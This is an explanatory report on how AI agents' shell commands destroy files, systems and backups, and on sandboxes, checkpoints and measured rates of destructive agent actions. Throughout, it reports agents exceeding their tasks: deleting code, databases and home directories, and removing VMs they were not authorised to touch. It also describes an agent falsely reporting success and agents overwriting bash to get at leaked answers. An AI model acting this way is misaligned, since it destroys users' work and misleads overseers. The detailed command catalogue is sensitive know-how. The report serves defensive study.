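# Can sandboxes and checkpoints protect an AI agent's environment from destructive commands?

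## What does it mean for a command to damage the environment itself?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. For many agents, the most powerful tool is the shell, a program that runs typed commands. Agents use it to write and test software, install packages, administer servers and clean up data, but they can also use it to delete or corrupt the machine they are working on, which is their environment. People protect the environment mainly with sandboxes, which limit what a command can reach, and checkpoints, which save a state of the environment so that it can be restored. A checkpoint helps only if it survives the destructive command, and that depends on where it is stored.

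### From the model's text to the machine

A language model produces text. OpenAI says of the shell tool it offers developers that a model "can only propose shell commands". A separate program, the harness, carries them out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two work together. The user starts the agent in a project directory and gives it a task. The harness sends the task to the model, which replies with a structured request to use a tool, for example to run a command. The harness may ask the user for approval, then runs the command and sends the output back to the model, which makes its next request. A session can go through hundreds of these rounds. Products such as Claude Code and Codex also have built-in tools for reading and editing files. The harness implements these tools itself, so it can check each use of them, but the shell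 tool accepts any command.

When the shell receives a line such as `rm -rf build`, it looks for a program file called `rm` in a short list of directories and starts it as a new process. A few commands, such as `echo` and `cd`, are built into the shell, but nearly all others are separate files on the disk. The new process has the privileges of the account running the shell. On a personal machine that is usually the user's own account, but inside a sandbox it may be root, the administrator account, which ordinary file permissions do not restrict.

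### What a command can reach

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's environment into two parts: local files and processes, and the state of remote services. Understanding damage requires looking at the environment in slightly more detail.

A filesystem keeps files in a tree of directories. Deleting a file removes its name from the tree, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, frees the space once no remaining name or running program refers to the contents. Programs, libraries, settings and logs are files in the same tree as the user's documents, so a delete command with the wrong path can remove all of them. A command can also act on processes, which are running programs with their own memory and open files. Killing a database server does harm even if every file on the disk stays intact.

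The kernel allocates memory to processes and carries out their file operations. Ordinary commands should not be able to break it, but occasionally they do. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One agent ran `grep`, which searches files for a piece of text, on the whole file tree from the root down. The search reached `/proc`, a directory whose "files" are really views of the kernel's own data, and reading one of them, `/proc/kpagecgroup`, triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another agent ran `yes`, a program that prints the letter y until something stops it. The platform records command output so that users can fetch it later, and it wrote tens of gigabytes of this output to storage. Neither command deletes anything, and Huang and colleagues class both incidents as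 mistakes rather than deliberate attempts at damage.

The kernel presents a disk as a block device, a numbered series of blocks with no division into files. The filesystem sits on top of this device and uses some of the blocks to record which blocks make up each file. Linux also exposes the whole device under a name such as `/dev/sda`, and a process with enough privilege can bypass the filesystem and write to it directly. Such a write doesn't remove files in the usual sense, but overwriting a few megabytes in the wrong place can make the entire directory tree unreadable.

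A command can also send requests to systems outside the machine, such as a database, a code host or a cloud provider's control interface. The agent can change data there only through the operations the service offers, which may not include an undo.

### Sandbox, checkpoint and rollback

A sandbox is a boundary around the agent's commands that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces. A container is the lightest common kind of sandbox that can run a full set of Linux tools. It gives a group of processes its own view of the files and of other processes, but it shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. The choice between them determines which layers a command can damage. If a container crashes the kernel, every other container on that kernel stops too, and a single DSec machine can hold up to 3,200 containers. Zhong and colleagues note that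 a sandbox cannot prevent misuse of the files it leaves accessible, and those are usually the files the user wants the agent to work on.

A checkpoint is a saved state of some or all of the environment, and a rollback restores the environment to it. *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a system for very fast checkpoints, divides a sandbox's state into the filesystem and the memory of the running processes. If a rollback restores only one of these, the two can become inconsistent. For example, a server may keep using its old copy of a settings file that the rollback has replaced. Some well-known agent systems, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, reset the project's files with the version control program Git, which restores the files it tracks but not the running processes.

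Something also has to perform the rollback, either a program inside the environment or an external controller, which is a service outside the sandbox that creates, checkpoints, restores and deletes it. DSec uses an external controller. To pause one of its small virtual machines, the platform saves the machine's memory and execution state in a snapshot and ends the process running it. To resume the machine, the platform starts a new process and loads the snapshot. DeepSeek does this to free memory while a training job is suspended, but the same steps would work for a rollback, and they do not depend on a repair program inside the virtual machine.

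### Four kinds of damage

One and the same deletion can do quite different sorts of harm, depending on what lay at the path.

- Damage to the user's work inside the environment: source code, documents, results. In the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, agents overwrote source files with placeholder stubs, and one agent deleted all of a project's code when the user had asked it to delete only the files it had created.
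- Damage to the environment's ability to run. The shell or the libraries may be missing, the disk full, the kernel down. Another agent in the same collection set out to fix a missing header file and removed the entire toolchain, the set of programs that turns source code into software.
- Damage to the means of recovery, which include the saved states, the program that restores them and the credentials for the place that holds them.
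- Damage to things outside, such as rows in a remote database, or a password that has gone to a stranger and that nobody can make the stranger forget.

A user who loses a document still has a working machine on which to restore it. If a command leaves the environment unable to run, repair is harder because it also requires running commands. Suppose a command deletes the directories that hold the system's programs and shared libraries. A shell that was already open keeps running, because the kernel keeps a file's contents for as long as a process uses it, and the prompt looks normal. But `ls` is gone, along with the programs for copying files, unpacking archives and mounting disks, and very likely the restore program. If the command also deleted `/dev`, there is no longer a name by which to open the backup disk. The shell's built-in commands still work, so `echo *` can list the files in a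 directory, and a skilled administrator with an open session can still do a surprising amount of repair.

An agent whose harness starts a fresh shell for every command is worse off than that administrator. Once the shell's program file is gone, no further command can start, including any the agent might use to repair its mistake. The production system DSec has this dependence. Its command-running component starts the shell `bash` for some operations, and agents looking for leaked answers to their tasks have tried to overwrite the `bash` program file.

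If the sandbox is disposable, an environment that cannot run may be a small loss. DSec creates more than 5,000 sandboxes a second at its peak, so replacing one is routine. But the replacement lacks everything the agent had done since the start, including edited files, installed packages and running services. Recovering that work depends on a checkpoint, so damage to the means of recovery deserves its own category. Such damage is also easy to miss, because nothing stops working when a checkpoint disappears, and the user may find out only when trying to restore from it.

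Computer security specialists have long distinguished destroying the means of recovery from destroying data. *Inhibit System Recovery*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists single commands that delete all the shadow copies (built-in snapshots) on a Windows machine or every snapshot of a virtual machine on a VMware ESXi server. The entry describes people who destroy backups on purpose, often as part of extortion, so it isn't evidence of how often agents do so by accident. But the commands work the same way whatever the motive, and an agent might delete old snapshots just to free disk space. The catalogue's advice to store backups off the system and limit which accounts can access them applies in both cases.

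In April 2026, a coding agent at the startup PocketOS deleted the company's live database with one call to its cloud provider, Railway (TechSpot, *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, 2026). According to the founder, the backups were on the same storage volume, and Railway's interface let that call wipe the volume, including the backups, without any confirmation. The database and backups were therefore in a single failure domain, a group of things that one fault or command can destroy together. Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), so something must have survived where the call couldn't reach it. PocketOS couldn't access it without Railway, and had already begun to rebuild what it could by hand.

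### One deletion, two set-ups

Suppose an agent working in a directory called `/work` means to delete old build output in `/work/build` but runs `rm -rf /work` instead. The `-r` flag makes `rm` descend into every subdirectory, and `-f` stops it from prompting for confirmation. The command removes each file's name, then each empty directory, and finishes without an error message. The shell still works because the system's programs are outside `/work`.

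In one set-up, the harness copies the project into `/work/.checkpoints` before each command. A command that deletes `/work` also deletes these copies, including the complete and correct one made a second earlier. The restore program is still installed but has nothing to restore. Real systems can have a similar weakness. Git, for example, keeps a project's history in an ordinary directory named `.git`, normally inside the project, and Zhong and colleagues point out that the agent can delete or overwrite it.

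In the other set-up, an external controller takes a snapshot of the sandbox's disk before each command and stores it where no path or credential inside the sandbox leads, so the agent cannot delete it with `rm`. To recover, the controller stops the sandbox, restores the disk from the snapshot and restarts the sandbox. This works even if the deletion also removed the shell.

Both checkpoints held the same files and were equally fresh. The only difference was that the destructive command could reach one of them. Any assessment of a real system should therefore check whether a command that damages the environment can also reach the means of recovery.

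### Three conditions for recovery

Even if the snapshot is kept outside the environment, the controller can still fail to restore the files. Recovery in general depends on three conditions.

1. A good checkpoint survives. It has to lie outside the failure domain of the command, and it has to date from before the damage. A controller that takes one snapshot before every command and keeps only the latest ten will have thrown away the last good one after ten more commands, however safe its storage is.

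2. Someone or something notices the damage and can start the restore. In the example `rm` reported no error, and the agent believes that it has cleared some build output. One of the agents in the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied declared "No problems occurred" right after it had erased a file. Noticing is also not enough if the restore program needs a shell that no longer exists, or if only the cloud provider's staff can get at the surviving copy.

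3. The damage lies within what the checkpoint covers. The set of states that a rollback restores is its recovery boundary, and everything outside stays as it is. Anthropic warns in its documentation for Claude Code that the product's checkpoints do not track files that shell commands have modified, so its rewind function cannot undo those changes. A user could notice an `rm` at once, have every checkpoint intact and still not get the files back. The boundary matters just as much for remote services. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that cleans up records in a remote database and writes a local report of what it changed. A rollback of the local files alone undoes the report and leaves the database altered. To reverse that part takes a compensating action, a new operation that undoes the effect of the earlier one, such as writing the old values back into the rows, and this is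 possible only if something recorded the old values before the agent changed them.

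## Which commands can destroy an environment, and how does each do it?

Lists of destructive commands consist mostly of commands that delete or overwrite files. A typical list appears in Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, the manual for a checkpoint feature in the company's Hermes Agent. Hermes takes a checkpoint before `rm`, `rmdir`, `cp`, `install`, `mv`, `sed -i`, `truncate`, `dd`, `shred`, certain Git commands and any redirect of output into a file. Even `cp` can destroy data, because it replaces an existing file of the same name without asking. The list omits commands that change permissions, reformat a disk, kill processes or use up memory, which can also make an environment unusable, sometimes without deleting any files. Sorting commands by how they cause damage is more useful, because the mechanism determines which privileges a command needs, how the damage first shows and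 what remains to repair it with.

### Recursive deletion

`rm` deletes a file with the `unlink` system call (documented in *unlink(2)*), which removes the file's name. The contents remain while a program has the file open, so a server can keep answering requests from deleted files that it has already opened. The server fails when someone restarts it or when it needs a deleted file that it had not yet opened.

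Permission to delete a file depends on the directory that contains it. A user with write access to a directory can normally delete a read-only file there, even one owned by someone else. Shared directories such as `/tmp` carry a flag that prevents users from deleting each other's files. An agent running under an ordinary account can therefore delete the user's whole home directory but not the system's programs, while an agent running as root can delete both. Even root cannot delete a file on a read-only filesystem or a file with the "immutable" flag, though root can usually remove the flag first.

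The confirmation prompts in `rm` were designed for a person at a keyboard. The GNU version, which most Linux systems use, asks by default only about write-protected files, and only if its input comes from a terminal (GNU's *rm*). The `-f` flag turns off even those prompts. Harnesses often run commands without a terminal, in which case `rm` doesn't ask by default, even without `-f`.

The first symptom depends on which path was deleted. If it was a project, the loss may go unnoticed until the next build. If it was the system's directories, commands begin to fail with "not found". One contributor to the mailing-list thread *Dangers of remove command* (2012) recalled typing `rm -rf /tmp /*` as root instead of `rm -rf /tmp/*`. The extra space added everything in the root directory as a second target. The contributor became suspicious because the command was taking so long, but by then `/bin`,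 `/etc` and much of `/usr` were gone.

After such an accident, only the programs that were already running remain. *UNIX Recovery Legend* (Wolczko, 1986) describes how a group at the University of Manchester repaired a VAX minicomputer after a deletion of this kind. The text editor Emacs was still open and could create new files, but `mkdir` and `mv` were gone, so nobody could make the missing `/etc` directory to put them in. The group planned to write a small assembly language program that would create or rename the directory, assemble it on another VAX, and transfer it encoded as text.

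The contents of deleted files may also remain on the disk for a while. GNU warns that a file can usually be recovered after `rm`, and MITRE D3FEND's *Data Destruction* explains that deletion commands often remove only the pointers to a file. But the kernel can reuse the freed blocks at any time, and a running machine keeps writing logs and temporary files that may overwrite them. Many Linux distributions also send solid-state drives a weekly list of free blocks, after which the old contents are normally unreadable.

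### What root protection covers

By default, GNU `rm` stops with an error if told to recursively delete any directory that resolves to `/`, the root of the file tree. GNU's *Treating / specially* gives the example `rm -rf / tmp/junk`, where a stray space makes the root directory a target. In *Slash is Safe*, Beck recalls adding similar protection to another version of Unix.

The safeguard does not cover the directories directly below the root. When a user types `rm -rf /*`, the shell replaces `/*` with a list of everything in the root directory before it starts `rm`. The targets are then `/bin`, `/etc`, `/home` and so on. None of these is `/`, so the deletion goes ahead. In a report to GNU's maintainers titled *Bug*, Swinford (2021) complained that the similar pattern `/*/*` got past the check. Paul Eggert, who closed the report, replied that "rm operated as specified". His reply is reasonable,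 since `rm` receives the same arguments whether a person typed the list or the shell produced it, but the safeguard still catches only one of several forms of this mistake.

Deletion can also spread through mount points, the directories where another filesystem is attached to the directory tree. GNU describes a user who builds a throwaway system in a subdirectory, mounts `/home` inside it, forgets to unmount it and then deletes the subdirectory. This deletes everything in `/home` too. Sandboxes often use the same kind of mount to give access to the user's project. The option `--one-file-system` makes `rm` skip directories on other filesystems, but it doesn't help if the mounted directory is on the same filesystem as the one being deleted.

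Some programs named `rm` have a weaker check for the root directory than others. Ubuntu also packages a rewrite of the GNU tools in Rust. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-35349* (2026), versions of the Rust `rm` before 0.7.0 checked only the text of the path, so a path that led to the root through a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) passed the check. GNU `rm` instead records the root directory's identity at the start and compares every directory it enters with that record.

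### Writes beneath the filesystem

The program `dd` copies bytes, and people often use it to write a system image to a USB stick. If the user names the machine's own disk by mistake, `dd` overwrites it with the image. `dd` needs write access to the device file, which normally requires root or membership of a special group, and most containers don't expose the device. MITRE ATT&CK's *Disk Wipe* (2020) recommends that defenders watch for `dd`, `shred` and `wipe` commands that target a raw device such as `/dev/sda`.

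After such a write, the machine can look healthy for some time. The kernel keeps recently read file contents and directory entries in memory, and a write to the raw device changes the disk without changing those copies. `ls` still works, and so do the programs that the agent used in the last few minutes. A command crashes or ends in an input/output error when it needs data that is not in memory or that the kernel has dropped to make room. Meanwhile, the filesystem keeps saving changes according to the old layout, which can damage whatever the raw write put there. According to the kernel's help text for the setting *Allow writing to mounted block devices*, such a write will very likely corrupt the filesystem and can easily crash the kernel, because the filesystem has no practical way to detect it.

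A restart clears the memory and exposes the damage. The start of a disk usually holds the partition table, which records where each filesystem begins. On older machines, it also holds the first code that runs at startup. MITRE ATT&CK's *Disk Wipe: Disk Structure Wipe* explains that the computer cannot load an operating system without this information. If the overwrite was short, a specialist can often rebuild much of what was lost, because modern partition tables have a second copy at the end of the disk and ext4, a common Linux filesystem, keeps spare copies of its main record.

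Linux can block some of these writes. Kara (2023) added a kernel option that forbids them on any device with a mounted filesystem, and it appeared in Linux 6.8 in March 2024. Piccoli (2024), who documented the matching startup parameter, notes that the option also prevents tools from formatting a filesystem in use by mistake. But Linux still allows these writes by default because some legitimate repair tools depend on them. The option also probably doesn't stop a process from writing to a mounted partition, such as `/dev/sda1`, through the whole disk, `/dev/sda`. Ts'o (2023), in *Add config option to not allow writing to mounted devices*, quotes another kernel developer, Eric Biggers, who asked about this case and thought such writes would still be possible. A later patch for the openEuler distribution, *Add config to show info about opening a mounted device for write*, adds a way to detect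 them, since a write to the whole disk is likely to corrupt every mounted partition on it.

Reformatting with `mkfs` creates a new, empty filesystem on the device. The usual versions stop with an error if the device is mounted, but this check doesn't protect an unmounted data disk. Much of the old content may remain on the disk, but without the index that recorded which blocks belonged to which file.

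A discard goes further by marking blocks on the drive as no longer in use. According to Arch Linux's *blkdiscard(8)*, the `blkdiscard` command discards every block on the device unless the user specifies a range. A solid-state drive keeps a map from block numbers to physical memory cells. After a discard, it typically drops the map entries, and later reads of those blocks usually return zeros. On thinly provisioned storage, where a virtual disk takes up real space only as the guest fills it, the host can reuse the discarded space for other data. Undelete tools read old blocks by number, so in either case they find nothing.

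Some of the data may physically survive, because a drive can leave extra copies when it moves data internally to free up space. According to util-linux's *blkdiscard*, only a "secure" discard has to erase these copies too. Ordinary commands on the machine cannot read them, though, so an agent cannot use them to recover the data. The exit code does not reveal the mistake either, since `blkdiscard` returns 0, the usual code for success, after any discard that completes, even if the user chose the wrong device. On drives that support discarding, `mkfs` for ext4 also discards the whole device by default, so reformatting a solid-state drive often rules out undeletion as well.

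### Damage without deletion

GNU calls `chmod`, `chown` and `chgrp`, which change permissions and ownership, "arguably more dangerous" than `rm` when run on the whole tree. They work much faster, so they damage more files before an alert user can interrupt them. They also accept `/` by default, because tradition and the POSIX standard require it. Users can turn on an option to refuse `/`, but Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35338* (2026) describes how the Rust version of `chmod` checked only for a literal `/`, so `/../`, which means the same directory, got through. In May 2026 Ubuntu still listed the packages for its 24.04 and 25.10 releases as vulnerable.

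Running `chmod -R 000 /` as root removes all permissions from every file. Root can still read and write everything, but Linux does not let even root start a program that nobody has permission to execute, and that now includes `chmod` itself. A Python session that is already open could still change permissions, because it doesn't have to start a new program. Running `chmod -R 777 /` instead gives everyone every permission. Programs still start, but `sudo`, the command for acting as root, loses the special flag it depends on, and the remote login service SSH typically stops accepting a user's key once others can write to that user's home directory. The damage may go unnoticed until a login is refused hours later.

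In either case, the command destroys the record of which permissions each file had but leaves the file contents unchanged. Reinstalling packages restores the permissions on system files, but there is no reference copy of the permissions on the user's own files. An ordinary account can cause this damage only to files it owns.

Removing one shared library can do as much harm as removing thousands of files. Nearly every Linux program loads the C library, libc, when it starts. If libc is missing, new programs fail immediately, most with a message that a shared library could not be found, while programs already in memory keep running. Package managers normally require an extra confirmation before removing something so basic, but they are less strict about other packages. For instance, removing the system's copy of Python can also remove many administrative tools that depend on it, and an agent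 might try this to get a different Python version. Changing system packages requires root.

A wrong network setting may cut off whoever has to fix it, even though it leaves all files and processes intact. If an agent on a remote machine shuts down the network interface or adds a firewall rule that blocks all traffic, the harness loses its connection and the command appears never to finish. The agent then cannot send a command to undo the change. These changes need root or a specific network privilege. A restart often restores the old settings, unless the agent also changed the configuration files.

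### Running out of processes, memory or space

A command can also use up something that every other command needs. Ordinary accounts can do this, and it's easy to do by accident.

A system can run only a limited number of processes at once. A script that starts two copies of itself, each of which starts two more, reaches the limit within seconds. After that, the shell cannot create a new process and prints "Resource temporarily unavailable". In Bash, a common shell, `kill` is a built-in command partly so that it can run without starting a new process. This doesn't help an agent whose harness opens a new shell for each command, because each shell is itself a new process.

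Linux usually lets programs reserve more memory than the machine has, on the assumption that they won't all use what they reserved. If they do, the kernel kills a process to free some. It tends to kill processes that use a lot of memory, which are not always the ones that caused the shortage, so a faulty test script can get a large database killed. The sign is the word "Killed" or exit code 137. Before that, the machine may slow down so much that the harness times out. If a container reaches its own memory limit, the kernel kills a process inside that container. Files on disk survive, but the killed process's unsaved data is lost.

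When a disk is full and commands fail with "No space left on device", deleting files may not help. If the agent deletes an enormous log file that a server still has open, the space stays in use until the server closes the file, according to *unlink(2)*. The disk remains full, and the log no longer has a name by which to find it. Restarting the server frees the space. On a filesystem such as Btrfs, which writes changes to new locations instead of overwriting old data, even deletion needs some free space and can fail with the same message.

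The message can also appear on a disk with plenty of free space. Each file needs an inode, a small record of its owner, permissions and location on the disk. Ext4 fixes the number of inodes when the disk is formatted, so a program that creates millions of tiny files can use all the inodes while most of the disk is still empty. `df -i` shows inode use, which plain `df` leaves out.

Running out of disk space usually leaves existing data intact, but it can destroy a file that is being overwritten. Many programs save a file by emptying it and then writing the new version. If the disk is full at that moment, the old version is gone and the new one is incomplete or missing. A redirect with `>` carries the same risk because the shell empties the target before the command starts.

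### Killing the harness's helper process

Many harnesses run outside the sandbox and keep a small helper process inside it to receive each command, run it and return the output. The kernel treats the helper like any other process, so if the agent's commands run under the same account, they can kill it without special privileges.

An agent can destroy its environment without hostile intent. For example, an agent that wants to restart a Python test server it started might run `pkill python`, which kills every process of that name that the account has permission to signal. If the helper is also a Python program, the command kills it too. The broader command `kill -9 -1` kills nearly every process the caller has permission to kill.

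The harness gets a closed connection or a command timeout, either of which can look like an ordinary network fault. In principle this is the mildest kind of damage, because the files are intact, other programs may still be running, and only the helper has to be restarted. But the agent can't restart it, because the agent's commands went through the helper. In a container, the helper is sometimes the first process, in which case a forced kill from inside the container has no effect on it. If it does exit, for example in response to a request to stop, the kernel ends every other process in the container.

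### Deleting history and snapshots

Git commands destroy different things. `git reset --hard` returns tracked files to their last committed state and discards any later edits, which Git never stored. `git clean -fd` deletes files that Git does not track, such as notes or results that nobody has committed. Git normally keeps commits for some weeks after a command removes them from a branch, so a user who knows where to look can recover them. Deleting the `.git` directory removes all the stored commits, including those that were still recoverable, and requires only write access to the project.

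Snapshots of a filesystem or disk usually require root, and cloud snapshots require a credential for the provider's interface. MITRE ATT&CK lists deleting cloud snapshots, database backups, machine images and earlier versions of stored objects among the ways to inhibit system recovery. It also lists deleting backups in folders that sync with a cloud service, because syncing copies the deletion. For Linux, MITRE ATT&CK's *Behavioral Detection for T1490* (2025) advises defenders to look for commands that delete the system's rescue mode, backups of the filesystem table, or the boot partition.

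A command can destroy snapshots indirectly, by shrinking or filling the space that holds them. According to ATT&CK, the Ryuk ransomware reduced the storage that Windows sets aside for shadow copies, which forced the system to delete some of them. Ordinary work can have a similar effect on Linux. One traditional type of snapshot made by the volume manager LVM has a fixed amount of room for old versions of changed blocks. If an agent changes more data than fits, as a large build could, the snapshot becomes invalid. The first sign of any of these losses is usually a failed restore.

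### Firmware variables

Almost all the damage described so far is limited to the disk, so in the worst case someone can erase it and reinstall everything. But in early 2016, owners of certain laptops reported that recursively deleting the root directory had left their machines unable to start at all, which made even a fresh installation impossible.

This happened because Linux presents firmware settings as files under `/sys/firmware/efi/efivars`, and deleting a file deletes the setting. Modern PCs store these settings, such as the order in which to try the disks, in a small memory chip on the motherboard. Firmware should return to its defaults when settings are missing, but on some models it failed before it even reached its own settings screen. Replacing the disk could not fix the problem because the damage was on the motherboard.

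Making the directory read-only would have prevented this, but legitimate tools need to write there, for example to register a new operating system. Kernel developers instead set the immutable flag on all variables except a set of well-known standard ones, because of firmware bugs, according to the kernel's documentation. A stray `rm` now fails on the protected variables, although root can still remove the flag. The accident also required root and a physical machine with faulty firmware. A virtual machine's firmware is simulated, and the host can replace its variables. ATT&CK describes a comparable result for routers and other network devices, which can become inoperable if someone deletes the backup firmware, reformats the storage and restarts them.

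The table compares the classes. "Same account" means the account under which the agent's commands run.

| Class | Layer | Privilege needed | First symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive deletion | Files and directories | Write access to the directory; root for system files | "Not found" errors, or nothing until a program needs the file |
| Raw write, reformat or discard | Block device | Write access to the device, normally root | Errors once data is no longer in memory, or a failed restart |
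| Permission changes | File permissions and ownership | Ownership of the files; root for system files | "Permission denied" or a refused login |
| Removal of a core library or package | Installed software | Root | New programs fail while running ones continue |
| Broken network settings | Kernel network settings | Root or a network privilege | Lost connection; the command seems never to finish |
| Exhaustion | Processes, memory, disk space or inodes | None | Failure to start a process, "Killed", or "No space left on device" |
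| Killing the helper | Processes | Same account as the helper, or root | Closed connection or time-out |
| Deleting history or snapshots | Git data, storage layer or cloud service | Write access to the project; root or a cloud credential for snapshots | Usually none until a restore fails |
| Deleting firmware variables | Firmware of a physical machine | Root, and removal of the immutable flag on current kernels | The machine does not start |

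## How often do agents run destructive commands, and why do filters miss them?

Much of what outsiders know about agents' destructive commands comes from public complaints by users who lost files. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 such reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, and looked for the causes. The reports show how agents do damage, but not how often. Most of the available figures on frequency come from AI companies' tests of their own models.

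### What 290 public reports contain

Most of the reports (205) were GitHub issues, which users file to report faults in the harnesses. The others came from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws (11). They cover 13 harnesses, including Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

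They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits, where someone had demonstrated an attack, and 83 as weaknesses, where nobody had yet shown any effect. They defined categories for impact and cause by analysing 100 reports by hand, and an AI agent then labelled all 290. The researchers compared its labels with their own for the first 100, reviewed the rest and refined the definitions as they went. Their percentages for harm cover only the 207 incidents and exploits, and each excludes reports that lack the relevant information.

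Overwriting was the most common kind of harm (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaked secrets (17%). In 42% of the reports the harm reached beyond the project directory, to system files, the user's other files or secrets. Among the reports where the outcome was clear, 40% described permanent loss of everything affected (23%) or part of it (17%), such as work the user had not yet committed to Git. The damage was easy to repair in another 31%, often with a single Git command, and took considerable effort to repair in the remaining 29%.

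These are shares of reports. Nobody counted the harmless commands, so the rate per command is unknown. The shares are also no basis for ranking products, because Claude Code may have more users than Codex, or users more inclined to file issues. People are more likely to report a permanent loss than a file they quickly restored, so permanent losses probably make up less than 40% of all agents' mistakes.

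Zhong and colleagues found that in 130 of the 290 reports, the model chose an action that didn't match what the user wanted. It pursued the wrong goal in 76 reports, for example by deleting files that the user had wanted archived, and went beyond the scope of the task in 50. Only 27 reports involved incorrect use of a tool, such as the malformed quotation marks that caused one command to wipe a whole drive. (A report can have several causes.) In most of these cases, the command did what the agent meant it to, so a check for typing errors wouldn't have caught it.

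### Deletions since the study

In August 2026, developer Sebastien Guillemot lost his home directory, about 700 GB, during a test of deletion safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Guillemot was tired of agents leaving junk in `/tmp`, so he asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to write a script that would give each agent its own folder there and delete the folder afterwards. Fable started a second copy of itself to review the script for dangers. Anthropic's harness flagged the work as risky and switched to Opus 5, then to Opus 4.8.

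Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would refuse to delete `/tmp` and the home directory. The script correctly identified both as dangerous. But the test's cleanup step reused a variable that held the path of the home directory, so it started deleting that directory. Guillemot stopped the process too late. He had no daily backup but recovered most of the data from Git, the package manager Nix and the agents' session logs.

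A simplified version of such a test would set a variable `target` to the home directory, check that the safeguard refuses it, and finish with `rm -rf "$target"`. The safeguard works, but the cleanup command doesn't go through it. That command is an ordinary way to remove a temporary folder, and it is dangerous here only because of the value of `target`, which doesn't appear in the line.

Tom's Hardware suspects that the switch to a less capable model contributed, since Fable 5 is better at coding, but this is a guess about a single case. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions, which can be true even though the model deleted somebody's home directory.

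Two cases from autumn 2026 also began as cleanups. CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a Windows user who had asked Claude Code to analyse a machine learning competition. A helper agent decided to clear the temporary files left over from the analysis. Its command contained an error and instead deleted 116 GB of personal files and projects over about 50 minutes. The user could not recover most of them.

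In the second case, an agent was supposed to delete and rebuild a test copy that a developer had made of a project. The path in the command was correct this time, but according to Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026), the copy contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that link to other folders, which led to the developer's live files. The deletion followed these links and removed 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, along with some 7,300 that it was meant to remove. It also damaged the project's Git data, so that Git still listed thousands of file names but had lost part of the contents.

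### Measured rates

To measure how often agents run destructive commands, a tester has to choose a set of situations, let a model act in them and count the destructive commands it runs. The result depends heavily on which situations the tester chooses.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) includes a test of accidental data destruction. OpenAI gives the model a coding task in an environment where it has placed a user's changes and data so that they are easy to overwrite. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three new models, left the user's data intact in 83% of cases, compared with 88% for the older GPT-5.5. The smaller Terra and Luna scored 81% and 73%. OpenAI also measured how often a model both preserved the data and completed the task correctly, and Sol and GPT-5.5 tied at 44%. The scores may not be fully comparable, because OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary prompts and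 trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. Because the test situations are deliberately difficult, Sol's 17% failure rate is a poor guide to how often it would destroy data in ordinary use.

OpenAI ran another test closer to ordinary work. It took records of coding sessions inside the company, cut each one off at a fixed point and had both GPT-5.5 and Sol continue from there. In place of a real machine, a simulator model produced plausible command output, using a copy of the code and a database of real tool responses. A monitor rated the final turn for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 means an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The simulation was fairly realistic, since a model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the simulated one 42% of the time.

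Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. OpenAI presents the rates in a chart, and a blog post, *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), gives them as 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. These figures are second-hand and need some caution. The post also calls them rates of destructive behaviour, although level 3 includes disabling monitoring and uploading sensitive data. If the figures are right, a company whose Sol agents take 10,000 such turns a day would see about two level 3 actions a day, only some of which would be deletions.

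In one of OpenAI's examples of misbehaviour from real internal use, a user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines. Sol could not find machines with those names in one namespace, so it picked three others without asking, killed their active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later reported that uncommitted work on one of them might be lost. The user had approved this type of operation, but not on those machines.

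The newest figures are better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in simulated browsing and office work. A few days later, OpenAI added a caveat to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Half of Sol's rate would still be higher than GPT-5.5's if the blog's sixfold difference is right, although the two simulations may not be comparable.

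In Anthropic's tests, the rate of destructive actions depended heavily on whether the session started at a point where an earlier run had gone wrong. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a secondary summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed 0.8% of the time in a test of destructive actions in production systems, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Opus 4.5. *Claude Code*, from the same source, summarises another test, in which Anthropic selected transcripts where a model had done something destructive, cut them off just before that point and had models continue. Mythos Preview then acted destructively in roughly 15 to 25% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in 40 to 48%.

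The rates in each company's tests have mostly fallen, with Sol as an exception, but none is zero. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, the model on which Fable 5 is based, still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions.

Several benchmarks from 2026 address a different difficulty, deciding what counts as unwanted. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives an agent a casual request to clean up a directory of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, is a backup of credentials. The agent may delete only the two junk files, but it could easily mistake `.env.old` for junk because of its name. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses requests such as "prepare the directory for a clean run", which a well-meaning user might well type and an agent might read too broadly. It excludes requests that explicitly ask for the destructive result, since an agent that obeyed them would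 not be making a mistake.

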